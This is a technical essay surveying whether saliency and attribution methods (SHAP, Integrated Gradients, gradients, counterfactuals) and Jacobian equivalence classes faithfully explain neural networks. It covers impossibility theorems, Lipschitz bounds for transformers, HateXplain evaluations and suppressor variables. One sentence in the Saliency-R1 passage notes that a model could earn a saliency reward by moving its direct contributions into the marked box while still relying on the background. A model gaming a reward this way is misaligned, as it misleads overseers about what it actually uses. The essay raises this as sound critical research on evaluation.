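The theorem leaves open whether the scores work for models produced by real training. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were image collections (handwritten digits, clothes and small colour photos). To see how each network really behaved, they picked 20 test inputs per dataset and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range.

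They then tried to predict that behaviour from the scores. The recourse task was to say whether increasing or decreasing the feature would give the higher output on average. The spurious-feature task was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with each feature's minimum value as the baseline than with all zeros, but neither baseline was reliable, and a user couldn't have known in advance which to choose. The plain gradient did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, as did SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. On images, every method was near chance.

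The image results are less relevant than the table results to how people use saliency maps. Bilodeau and colleagues counted each pixel as a feature and tested ten at a time, while people usually look at whole regions of a map. A network's output may hardly change when one pixel of a dog's ear changes, even if the network depends on the ear. The networks were also small, and none was a transformer.

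The gradient's better results have a theoretical basis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine without error whether changing a feature changes the model's output, as long as the change is small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this even for the smallest changes, because they still depend on a baseline far from the input.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. The function sin(1000x)/1000 has the same gradient at x = 0 as f(x) = x, but it stops rising at about x = 0.0016 and never exceeds 0.001. A user who relied on its gradient to predict the effect of changing x by 0.1 would be badly wrong, and couldn't tell this from the gradient alone.

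### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues build the user's knowledge of the model into their definition of a useful explanation. Let F be the set of all functions the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the prediction at x₀ and then the explanation E narrows this set in two steps:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

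On a random sample of other inputs, the functions in each set can produce certain combinations of outputs. The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. An uninformative explanation rules out none of the combinations that were possible before it.

For example, suppose a user knows that a model is linear and that its output at (2, 1) is 2. Its output at (3, 1) could still be any number. If an explanation then gives the gradient as (1, 2), the model must be x1 + 2·x2 − 2, and its output at (3, 1) must be 3. But if the user already knew the gradient, the explanation would add nothing.

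This requirement goes beyond faithfulness. An explanation that just repeats the prediction is faithful but rules out no additional functions. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough either. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A gradient of 0 at x₀ therefore excludes only trees with a threshold exactly at x₀. Moving that threshold very slightly gives a tree that isn't excluded and makes the same predictions on the whole sample.

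Günther and colleagues prove the following results for common explanations:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slope | The gradient can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
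| Perfect anchor | No such case among decision trees | Always, for decision trees |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the slope does and the user also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | No such case among trees and continuous functions | Always, for these functions |

#### Gradients

The proof for gradients changes a function only very close to x₀. Given any function g in F_predict and a random sample, we can draw a ball around x₀ small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs. Near the centre of the ball, we replace g with the real model f, and we join the two smoothly inside the ball. The new function has f's prediction and gradient at x₀ but behaves like g on the whole sample. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out no behaviour on the sample that F_predict allows. Limiting the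 slope doesn't prevent this, because the gradient can still change quickly within the ball.

A limit β on how fast the gradient changes does prevent it. In that case,

|f(y) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀)·(y − x₀)| ≤ (β/2)·|y − x₀|²

For x1·x2, β is 1. A user who knows this and the gradient (1, 2) at (2, 1) can be sure that increasing x1 alone by less than 2 raises the output. If the user doesn't know β, the explanation can state a radius around the input and how fast the gradient can change within it. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with this addition are informative even when the user knows only that the model's gradient is continuous and limited in size.

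#### SHAP

SHAP scores depend on more of the input space, but this doesn't make them informative about other inputs. At (2, 1), they depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs at points where x1 = 2 or x2 = 1. If the data are continuous, a random sample almost never includes such a point. A deep tree can therefore have any outputs on the sample and still have the original scores, as long as its outputs elsewhere keep the overall average the same.

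The result holds even for models that add up a separate tree for each feature, although SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution in these models. If a tree can have any number of thresholds, the contribution at one value of income, for example, doesn't reveal the contribution at the next. But a tree with at most K levels can produce only 2ᴷ different outputs. Once a sample includes all of them, nothing else in the tree can vary to correct its average.

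Correlated features can cause the same problem in much simpler models. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each square of a grid and average to zero. SHAP is informative when the data can fall anywhere on the grid. But if the two features are always equal, all the data lie on the diagonal, and SHAP still evaluates the function at points off it. Changing the function's values at those points can produce any permitted scores without changing any prediction on real data.

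#### Anchors and counterfactuals

The small model's anchor x1 ≥ 1.7 has no exceptions, so it fixes the label for a region that random inputs can fall into. The anchor x1 ≥ 1 has a precision of about 0.98. If the model could be a tree of any depth, this second anchor is uninformative, because its rare exceptions might include every point in the sample.

That verdict shows how strict the definition is. If 100 random inputs satisfy the rule, the chance that all of them get the opposite label is 0.02¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Günther and colleagues still count this as possible, so by their definition the anchor rules nothing out, even though it is very useful for predicting the labels. The same is true of the average output that SHAP scores reveal. Both methods would probably fare better under a version of the theory that used high probabilities instead of certainties, which Günther and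 colleagues leave for future work.

Extending a counterfactual to other inputs often requires a limit on the model's slope. A function is Lipschitz, with constant L, if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. The small model labels the weak counterfactual (0.5, 1) negative because its output there is 0.5, below the threshold of 1. That label alone doesn't establish the label of any nearby input. But if both coordinates stay between 0 and 3, L is 4.24 for this model. The counterfactual's output is 0.5 below the threshold, so every permitted input within 0.5/4.24 ≈ 0.12 of it is also negative.

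A strong counterfactual doesn't need this help, but the search programs used in practice can't guarantee one. Searching for the closest counterfactual by changing one feature at a time is easier, but it isn't a substitute, because it covers only a few lines through the input and random inputs don't lie on those lines.

#### Many explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient, SHAP explanation or weak counterfactual is uninformative for one of these rich sets of functions, any finite number of them is too. A function can match each explanation by changing only in a separate tiny region, so the explanations don't constrain it anywhere else. The result also covers imperfect anchors if they don't overlap, since overlapping ones can combine into a perfect anchor. Treating SHAP scores averaged over many inputs as a description of the whole model is therefore risky.

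### Traced points in an equivalence class

Günther and colleagues don't discuss equivalence classes, but their proof for gradients appears to apply to them too. Suppose SiMEC traces 1,000 inputs that all receive the same output. We can start with any differentiable function that has the right output at the starting point, draw a random sample, and put a ball around each traced point small enough to miss the sample. Near the centres of the balls, we replace the function with the model, and we join the two smoothly.

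Any differentiable function can be changed near the traced points so that it agrees with the model at each of them and has the same null directions there, while its outputs on a sample of other inputs stay the same. Someone who knows only that the model is differentiable therefore can't infer from a finite list of traced points how it behaves on other inputs.

Longer runs wouldn't change this. For x1·x2, even knowing the complete curve of inputs with output 2 wouldn't determine the output for a random input, which has no chance of lying on that curve. But if a class fills a whole region, such as the half-space where ReLU(3·x1) is 0, a full description of it would determine the output for a positive share of inputs, much as a perfect anchor determines the label.

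A known limit L on the slope also makes each traced point informative about nearby inputs. For the small model, L = 4.24, so the output stays within 0.085 of 2 at every permitted input within 0.02 of a traced point. The list of traced points therefore describes a chain of small regions. In a transformer's embedding space, which has thousands of dimensions, such regions would cover a tiny share of the possible inputs unless L were very small.

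The traced points still describe the model accurately. If the model gives two photos the same probabilities, that may be all a user needs to know, but a third photo resembling both might receive different ones.

### Trained networks, direct queries and other kinds of data

One objection to these theorems is that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. The proofs rely on models that change abruptly in exactly the wrong places, and gradient descent on real data may never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory can't rule this out.

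The available evidence gives this reply limited support. In their experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients still failed on networks trained in the ordinary way. Trained image networks also change abruptly. In a great many of them, a change too small to see can flip the label, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Salman and colleagues give an example with a transformer, in which a photo of a cat had nearly the same vector as a racing car. A defender who uses this reply has to say which functions training excludes and give evidence for this. That would amount to choosing a smaller F, which both groups agree can make explanations work.

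Some networks show signs that this is possible. Günther and colleagues note that input gradients are often noisy in ordinary image networks but frequently make sense to people in networks trained to resist small changes. This fits their theorem, although they leave a careful study of images for later.

It is more practical to skip the explanation and query the model. To find out whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, a user can change those pixels and see what happens. A single large change in the output proves that they do. Failing to find one is harder to interpret, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can be strong evidence that they don't if the model is Lipschitz.

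Suppose the output somewhere changes by at least ε when p features vary within a range of δ. By their formula, n random queries detect the change with probability

1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

For L = 1, an output change of 1% and a feature range of 5%, the inner fraction is 0.4. With one feature, five queries detect the change 92% of the time. With ten pixels, a single query succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so a 90% chance of detection takes about 22,000 queries. (Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000.) A program can run that many on a small classifier. With 100 pixels, it would take about 10⁴⁰ queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method that works for every such model can do much better in the worst case.

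Direct queries work well for precise questions about a few features. But a negative result is only informative if L is known, so direct queries still require knowledge about the model.

Another possible objection is that the theorems cover only some kinds of input. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tables of numbers and leave text and language models for future research. Their argument about gradients should extend to images, because it requires only that random inputs never exactly match the explained one. Whether it extends to text is less clear, because there are finitely many sentences of a given length, so a random sample has a small chance of including the explained sentence. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume continuous inputs, though they expect similar results for discrete features with more than a few possible values.

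An uninformative explanation can still be useful. Günther and colleagues see little harm in one that helps someone debug code or explore data, where a wrong hint wastes only some time. A saliency map that makes a doctor suspect the network relies on a hospital stamp is useful if the doctor then tests the stamp's effect directly, instead of treating the map as the test.

### What bound would make a transformer's explanations informative

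The kind of bound a user needs depends on the explanation. A known Lipschitz constant is enough for traced points and for counterfactuals with scores. A gradient needs a limit on β, the rate at which the gradient changes. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a Lipschitz constant doesn't help in general, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still holds when every possible model has limited slope.

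Any finite bound can satisfy the formal definition, but a useful one must reach as far as the edits people ask about. Brau and colleagues explain how to calculate this reach for a label. If the highest label score exceeds the next by m, and the scores are Lipschitz with constant L, the label can't change within a distance of

m / (√2 · L)

Suppose that replacing a word moves its embedding by a distance of 1, and the two label scores are 2 and 0. To guarantee that no such replacement changes the label, L must be at most 1.41. If a score's gradient in the direction of the new word is 1, β must be below 2 to guarantee that the replacement raises that score.

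Ordinary transformers have no known bounds near these values. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. This is because attention, like the small model, multiplies parts of its input together. The gradient of x1·x2 is (x2, x1), which grows without limit as the inputs grow.

A bound exists if the inputs stay within a fixed range, and according to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the normalization step before attention keeps them in such a range. But *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes a bound of this type that covers only one attention layer and grows with the square root of the text's length. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a bound that depends on the particular input, but it also applies only to individual attention blocks, not to a whole model.

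The simplest way to bound a whole network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the bounds of its layers. Twelve layers with a constant of 10 each give 10¹², even if no input triggers the worst case in all of them at once. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of the weights. A model with a constant below 10 predicted the next word piece correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits until their model matched the ordinary one's accuracy, the bound on its constant rose to 10²⁶⁴. With a score gap of 2, that bound would guarantee the label only within a distance of about 10⁻²⁶⁴.

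The 10²⁶⁴ bound probably reflects the method of calculation more than the model. In the model with that bound, the largest internal activation on a batch of 393,000 word pieces was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. A calculation around one input might therefore give a much tighter bound, but small activations on one batch don't prove that it would.

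Networks designed for the purpose do better. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales image networks with known Lipschitz constants to billions of parameters and reports guarantees on ImageNet photos for changes within set distances, one of which is 36/255, or about 0.14. Spread evenly over a photo of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that size is less than a tenth of one brightness level per colour value, far smaller than the change made by replacing a background. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer whose layers have limited slope by design, although its attention layers need settings that depend on the input range.

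Randomized smoothing may be the most practical option for a transformer already in use. As Brau and colleagues describe it, this method adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that the model gives most often. A larger majority means the label is guaranteed, at a chosen level of confidence, within a greater distance of the input. The method works with any existing classifier, but each prediction takes many runs of the model. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it could support an explanation of a hospital's or lender's decisions only if the hospital or lender used that classifier to make them.

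## Saliency and equivalence classes compared on transformers

Without known bounds of this kind, saliency scores and equivalence classes can describe a transformer reliably only near the inputs that people have examined. The plain gradient and equivalence classes also both come from the Jacobian. Gradient saliency summarizes the directions in which the output changes, while an equivalence class follows the directions that leave the output unchanged.

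### Two ways to read one Jacobian

At (2, 1), the small model's Jacobian is the row (1, 2). Every small step from that point is the sum of a step along (1, 2) and a step along the null direction (2, −1). For example, raising x1 by 0.1 combines (0.02, 0.04), which raises the output by 0.1, with (0.08, −0.04), which leaves it unchanged to first order. So far, the two explanations contain nearly the same information, because the gradient determines the null directions and can be recovered from them except for its length and sign.

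A saliency map reduces the gradient to one score for each part of the input, usually without a sign, while SiMEC takes a small step along a null direction and computes a new Jacobian. The table shows what someone could predict from each explanation about three edits to the input (2, 1). The prediction from the saliency scores is the sum of each score times the size of the change in its input.

| Edited input | Actual change in output | From the scores (1, 2) | From the full Jacobian at (2, 1) | From the complete equivalence class |
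|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | Up to 1 | 1 | No estimate, because the point is outside the class |
| (2.5, 0.8) | 0 | Up to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (4, 0.5) | 0 | Up to 3 | 1 | 0 |

The unsigned scores fail on the last two edits because they can't show that two effects cancel. The full Jacobian captures the cancellation but becomes less accurate as the step grows. The equivalence class is exact for the last two edits but is of no use for the first.

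Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't fit this scheme, because they also depend on what the model does far from the input.

### The importance score in the 2024 paper

The 2024 version of the paper on SiMEC used the pullback metric to produce a saliency map of its own. The small model's metric at (2, 1) is [[1, 2], [2, 4]]. Its diagonal entries, 1 and 4, are the squares of the gradient scores, and the 2 outside the diagonal records how the two inputs act together. In a transformer, each word piece or patch has a whole block of the metric instead of a single diagonal entry. If Jₜ stands for the columns of the Jacobian that belong to embedding t, Benfenati and colleagues score that embedding by the largest eigenvalue of its block:

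scoreₜ = λmax(JₜᵀJₜ) = the largest value of |Jₜv|² over all steps v of length 1

The score is the largest squared change in the output that a step of length 1 in the embedding could cause, to first order. If the model has one output, Jₜ is a single row, the gradient gₜ, and the score is |gₜ|², so the ranking is the same as for gradient saliency. The ranking is also the same for a classifier with two labels, because the two probabilities add to 1. The rows are therefore gₜ and −gₜ, and the score is 2|gₜ|².

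The gradient and eigenvalue rankings can differ only with three or more labels. Suppose a classifier labels a comment "offensive", and each word has only one direction that matters. A unit step for word A moves probability from "neutral" to "hate speech" at a rate of 0.3, and a unit step for word B moves it from "neutral" to "offensive" at a rate of 0.1. The gradient of "offensive" gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.1, while the eigenvalues are 0.18 for A and 0.02 for B. The eigenvalue score shows which word could most affect the probabilities as a whole, which isn't quite the same as why the comment received its label.

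A word can have a high score and still be free to change in most directions of the embedding space. With three labels, each word's block has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so even the highest-scoring word has at least 766 perpendicular null directions among its 768 dimensions.

The scores also depend on the distance used to compare outputs. Benfenati and colleagues use the ordinary distance between two lists of probabilities. A common alternative, the Fisher metric, divides each squared change by the probability, so changes to unlikely labels count for more. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. One word can move 0.01 from the first label to the second, and another can move 0.005 from the first to the third. The first word is four times as important as the second by the ordinary distance (0.0002 against 0.00005), but the second is about twice as important as the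 first by the Fisher metric (0.0025 against 0.0012). Both measures are zero only when no probability changes, so they give the same null directions and the same equivalence class.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher metric to explain language models. The method finds the direction in which a change to the model's last hidden vector most affects the next-word probabilities, and scores each word in the prompt by the length of its gradient along that direction. This takes a single backward pass. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues tested the method on six models and two datasets by removing high-scoring words. This score and a related one for the model's confidence significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Removal tests have weaknesses, but unlike the test Benfenati and colleagues chose, they compare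 scores with the model's behaviour.

### The comparison on HateXplain

HateXplain contains 20,147 social media posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech, in which annotators marked the words that supported their label. Benfenati and colleagues gave each word a target value equal to the share of annotators who marked it. They then compared these values with each method's scores using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

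| Method | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| Relevancy method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.583 | 0.318 |

Benfenati and colleagues concluded that their method was better at finding the words to which the classifier is most sensitive, but their results don't support the claim that it was better than the relevancy method. If they used all 1,924 sentences in the test set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.010, so their method's lead of 0.007 is only 0.7 standard errors. An unpaired comparison would need about 15,500 sentences for this lead to reach two standard errors. A paired test might be more sensitive, since all three methods scored the same sentences, but it requires the results for each sentence.

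The lead over rollout is about 12 standard errors, so it is not due to chance. But cosine similarity gives even uninformative maps fairly high scores. In a ten-word sentence with three marked words, a map that gave every word the same score would get 0.55, so rollout's 0.583 may be little better than a uniform map.

The annotators also disagreed with one another. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.46 for HateXplain, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.84 for film reviews, but those annotators had the easier task of checking words that a language model had already picked.

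### Why agreement with annotators measures plausibility

Even a large, significant lead on HateXplain would not show that a map is faithful, because the annotators explained their own judgement and never examined the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels posts as hate speech whenever they mention a certain religion, and one such post also contains a slur. Annotators would mark the slur, so a map that wrongly highlighted it would score well. A faithful map would highlight the name of the religion, revealing the error that a moderator most needs to discover, but it would score badly because the annotators had not marked that word.

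*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) treats overlap with human marks as a sign of plausibility only, and recommends evaluating faithfulness separately. The two measures can rank methods differently. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared four methods on HateXplain. Attention weights matched the annotators' words best, with an overlap score of 0.58 against 0.39 for Integrated Gradients. But removing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.72 against 0.64. The researchers also used each method to train its own classifier, so the scores describe four different models and don't cleanly compare the methods.

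*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.28 on HateXplain between an explanation's overlap with human marks and its comprehensiveness, the drop in the output after removing the chosen words. Explanations that were more plausible, in that they overlapped more with the human marks, were if anything slightly less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness.

Training can also raise agreement directly. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained to put its attention on the words people marked. As the researchers gave this goal more weight, the overlap score rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while label accuracy stayed about the same. The overlap score doesn't show whether the training changed how the classifier processes a post or only where its attention weights fall. The classifier's attention did worse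 on comprehensiveness than LIME's explanations of another classifier, BERT-HateXplain.

Work on images uses the same yardstick. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about pictures, using data in which a box marks the part of each picture that matters for the answer. During reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward equal to the share of its saliency that falls inside the box, which the researchers describe as a measure of faithfulness. After training, the point with the highest saliency score fell inside the box for 38.6% of test pictures, compared with 24.5% for the original model and 32.6% for a model given the same kind of training without the saliency reward.

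A low share inside the box, like low agreement with marked words, can result from either a bad map or a bad model. The share is easier to defend as a training goal. The model trained with the saliency reward scored an average of 1.5 percentage points higher on nine benchmarks than the one trained without it, so the reward seems to have improved how the model uses pictures. But the map counts only the direct contributions of image patches to the answer, and Gong and colleagues concede that it may not be the most faithful one available. A model could in principle earn the reward by moving its direct contributions into the box while still using the background indirectly.

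They also tested faithfulness properly, by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the probability the model still gave its own answer. On photo captions, deleting 5% of the pixels reduced that probability to 71% of its original value with their map and 76% with AttnLRP's. This test, which doesn't use the boxes, supports the map as an account of the model.

### The 2025 version and later work

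The main text of the 2025 version leaves out the importance score and the comparison on HateXplain. It still relies on saliency, because the text experiments use an attribution score to choose the single word piece that SiMEC or SiMExp may change. If the score overlooks a word that matters, the exploration won't reveal the mistake, because it only changes the chosen piece.

In their conference slides, Benfenati and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring the geometry of the embedding space. This is a fair objection to methods that change the input arbitrarily, but a weaker one to gradient saliency, which uses the same Jacobian as their own method. The slides include no comparison with saliency methods. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for its main track, but the reviewers' reports don't appear to be public.

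Two groups published related work in autumn 2026, one on images and one on text. Both measured how much the pullback metric reveals about larger changes, but neither tested equivalence classes as explanations.

### Images

Both methods suit images fairly well. A pixel can change by a small amount, so the slight changes that a gradient describes correspond to real images, or nearly so. Benfenati and colleagues also built invertible embedding layers into their image models, so anyone can convert a traced point into an image and run it through the model again.

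In the 2024 paper's heatmap for a handwritten 6, the eigenvalue score was high on parts of the 6 and on the empty area at the upper right, where white ink would turn the digit into an 8. Gradient times input would miss the empty area. Benfenati and colleagues describe their map as more precise than rollout's and less noisy than the relevancy method's, but they judged this by eye.

A heatmap is easier to use than an image traced within the same equivalence class, because it shows at a glance which regions the output is sensitive to. The traced image may look identical to the original, so a reader would have to subtract one from the other to find the changes. Even then, some of the changes may preserve the output only when made together.

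Whether one score per patch is a good summary depends on the model. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, calculated the pullback metric from the vectors inside several image transformers. They trained a small network to predict an importance score for each patch from the metric, then merged or removed the patches with the lowest scores. In DINOv2, which turns an image into a single vector, the patches with the lowest scores hardly mattered. Merging the lowest 10% changed that vector by 0.007 on their scale, compared with 0.36 for patches chosen at random. With half of the patches merged, the changes were 2.09 and 3.44.

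The scores worked less well in a model that estimates the distance to each part of a scene. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of patches added more error than removing random ones (4.86 against 3.70), and with half of the patches removed, the scores were only slightly better than chance (3.08 against 3.29). Bond and colleagues give a theoretical reason by proving that if a direction that affects the output is spread evenly over the patches, any method that scores patches separately and adds up the scores will rate it about the same as a random direction.

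To see why, suppose the output is the sum of four patches' brightness values, so every patch has a score of 1. Raising all four by 0.1 raises the output by 0.4, but raising two by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The scores are the same in both cases, but the null directions distinguish them. The theorem may not fully explain the failure, though. In the distance model, the small network's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the scores it was meant to predict, compared with 0.998 in DINOv2.

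Saliency takes less computation, since a gradient map needs one backward pass and the eigenvalue score needs one per label. Because JₜJₜᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JₜᵀJₜ, a program can work with a 10 × 10 matrix for ten labels. SiMEC repeats the calculation at every step, and in the 2024 tests, 1,000 steps on a handwritten digit took 339 seconds on average. A simple trial-and-error search produced up to 36,000 images in the same time. But after Benfenati and colleagues discarded images with almost no variation in colour, an average of 19 were left from that search, while all 1,000 of SiMEC's images passed.

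Storage also becomes a problem in larger models. Bond and colleagues estimate that the full metric for a standard image transformer has about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries. They avoid storing it by calculating only its products with chosen vectors. About 140 pairs of these calculations were enough to estimate how concentrated a model's sensitivity was.

### Text

For text, both methods describe slight changes to embeddings, but people want to know about changes to words. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two. They wrote messages that bank customers might send to a chatbot and, for each of 200 messages, made 50 variants by replacing a single token with a similar one. They ran every variant through two language models and recorded how much the probabilities for the first word of the reply changed. They then checked whether the pullback metric correctly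 ranked each message's 50 replacements by the size of that change.

| Predictor of the change | Rank correlation, Qwen3-0.6B | Rank correlation, GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher pullback metric at the original message | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher pullback metric at the edited message | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fisher pullback metric added up along the straight path between them | 0.90 | 0.94 |

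The Jacobian at the original message poorly predicts the effect of replacing a word. For Qwen3, it predicted no better than a distance that ignores the model. A gradient map also discards the direction of the change, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. The Jacobian fails because replacing a word is too large a step for it to remain accurate. Halfway between two words, at embeddings that match no word, GPT-2 was about four times as sensitive as at either word.

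In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3 reply in French, which was the most disruptive of the 50 replacements. The metric at the original message ranked it 26th, while the path calculation ranked it second. More generally, replacing function words such as pronouns and prepositions had the largest effects, but the metric at the original message ranked these replacements among the mildest. If hate-speech classifiers behave similarly, a gradient score could direct SiMEC away from the words whose replacement matters most.

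The path calculation takes six passes through the model, while running the edited message takes one and gives the exact answer, so the calculation isn't a practical shortcut. It is useful as evidence that the metric works if a program follows it closely enough, as SiMEC also tries to do.

Equivalence classes have a related weakness on text. Real messages are isolated points in embedding space, so a path of null steps may never come near one, even though there are many null directions. A nine-token message to Qwen3 has 9,216 embedding numbers. The model chooses among about 152,000 tokens, but everything that reaches the output passes through a vector of 1,024 numbers, so at least 8,192 directions are null.

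A user therefore has to decode the traced embedding and run the resulting sentence through the classifier. In the 2024 version, Benfenati and colleagues took the decoder's five most likely words for each changed embedding, built five alternative sentences from them, and ran those through the classifier. The explanation is then a list of real sentences with the classifier's measured output for each. It doesn't depend on the theory being exact, because the exploration only suggests which sentences to try. The method is slow, though, taking about two hours per sentence on average for 1,000 steps.

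Highlighted words are quicker to read than alternative sentences, but they can also be confusing. In the 2024 paper's example of an offensive sentence, the highest-scoring pieces were "politicians", "corrupt", "eit" from the middle of "deceitful", and the classification token, which isn't part of the sentence. A user can't edit that token, so its score doesn't help them decide what change to try.

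The claims that each explanation supports are narrower for text than for images:

| | A high gradient score supports | A traced input supports |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A slight change to this patch can noticeably change the output | The model gives these two images nearly the same probabilities |
| Text | A slight change to this word's embedding can noticeably change the output, but replacing the word may not | The model gives these two embeddings nearly the same probabilities, and the decoded sentences too if someone has run them |

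### An experiment that would compare them fairly

A fair test would ask both explanations to predict the same thing, and the most useful candidate is the effect of edits that people might actually make. Cavanagh and colleagues' design already does this for the pullback metric, but it includes neither saliency maps nor traced equivalence classes. An extended version could work as follows:

1. Train one image classifier and one text classifier with planted reasons, including a pair of features whose effects cancel. Confirm on new inputs that the classifiers use them.
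2. For each test input, prepare about 50 edits before computing any explanation. Some should change one patch or word, and others should change two at once. Run the model on all of them and record the change in its probabilities.
3. Give every method the same number of passes through the network. If SiMEC uses 1,000 Jacobians, a saliency method may average its scores over many noisy copies of the input.
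4. Turn each explanation into a predicted change for every edit. For a saliency map, multiply the score of each changed part by the size of its change and add the results. For an equivalence class, use the pullback length of the straight path from the nearest traced point to the edited input, and count that calculation towards the limit on passes.
5. Compare the predicted and actual rankings separately for each input, and test the differences between methods in pairs.

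The comparison also needs random scores, ordinary distance and the pullback metric at the original input as baselines. A fourth baseline should use the same number of passes to run other edited inputs, then predict the result of each new edit from the most similar one already tried. For text, the edits must be real sentences, so that decoding errors count against the method that needs a decoder.

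The derivation from the Jacobian suggests that saliency scores should do about as well as equivalence classes on small edits to one patch, and worse on pairs of changes that cancel. For single-word replacements, both could do worse than the baseline that tries other words. In that case, neither explanation would be worth computing for someone who can query the model.

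## Whether an explanation of the model supports a claim about the world

An explanation that correctly predicted the model's response to every edit would still describe only the model. Many people want to use explanations for more than that, such as finding genes that influence a disease or choosing a treatment. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even a faithful explanation can mislead people who use it this way.

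The simplest example has two inputs. Suppose an instrument is meant to measure Y, but its reading is X1 = Y − X2, where X2 is a disturbance independent of Y. A second sensor records X2. The best linear model of Y is X1 + X2, which equals Y exactly because the disturbance cancels. When Y is 3, a disturbance of 2 gives a reading of 1 and a disturbance of 5 gives a reading of −2, but the model returns 3 in both cases. Both inputs have a weight of 1, although X2 alone carries no information about Y.

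### Suppressor variables

An input like X2 is called a suppressor variable. It is not statistically associated with the target, but it improves predictions because it is related to an input that is. Its weight can be arbitrarily large. If the reading were X1 = Y − 10·X2, the best model would give X2 ten times the weight of X1.

Haufe and colleagues give age as a realistic example of a suppressor. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusually high. In photos, lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target can be suppressors. For example, a network that judges whether fruit is ripe from its colour may use a patch of wall to correct for the light in the room. A saliency map that highlights the wall is then faithful to the network, even though the wall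 is unrelated to ripeness.

Nothing calculated from a model's function alone can show whether an input is a suppressor, as the small model x1·x2 illustrates. Suppose a light meter sits behind a randomly chosen filter, X1 is the reading, and X2 is the factor by which the filter weakens the light. The true brightness is X1·X2, and X2 is a suppressor. The same function could instead predict crop yield from water and fertiliser, both of which may affect the yield. In both cases, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (1, 1) at the input (2, 1), and the equivalence class is the same curve.

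### Which methods credit them

At the point (1, 2), the gradient of X1 + X2 is (1, 1). Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, all with a zero baseline, give (1, 2), so X2 gets two thirds of the credit even though it carries no information about Y. A deletion test supports this ranking, because setting X2 to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting X1 to 0 lowers it by 1. The closest point with an output of 0 is (−0.5, 0.5), so a counterfactual changes both inputs equally.

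Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a similar problem with two labels and correlated noise. The following methods all credited the suppressor:

- gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation
- LIME and two versions of SHAP
- counterfactuals
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature
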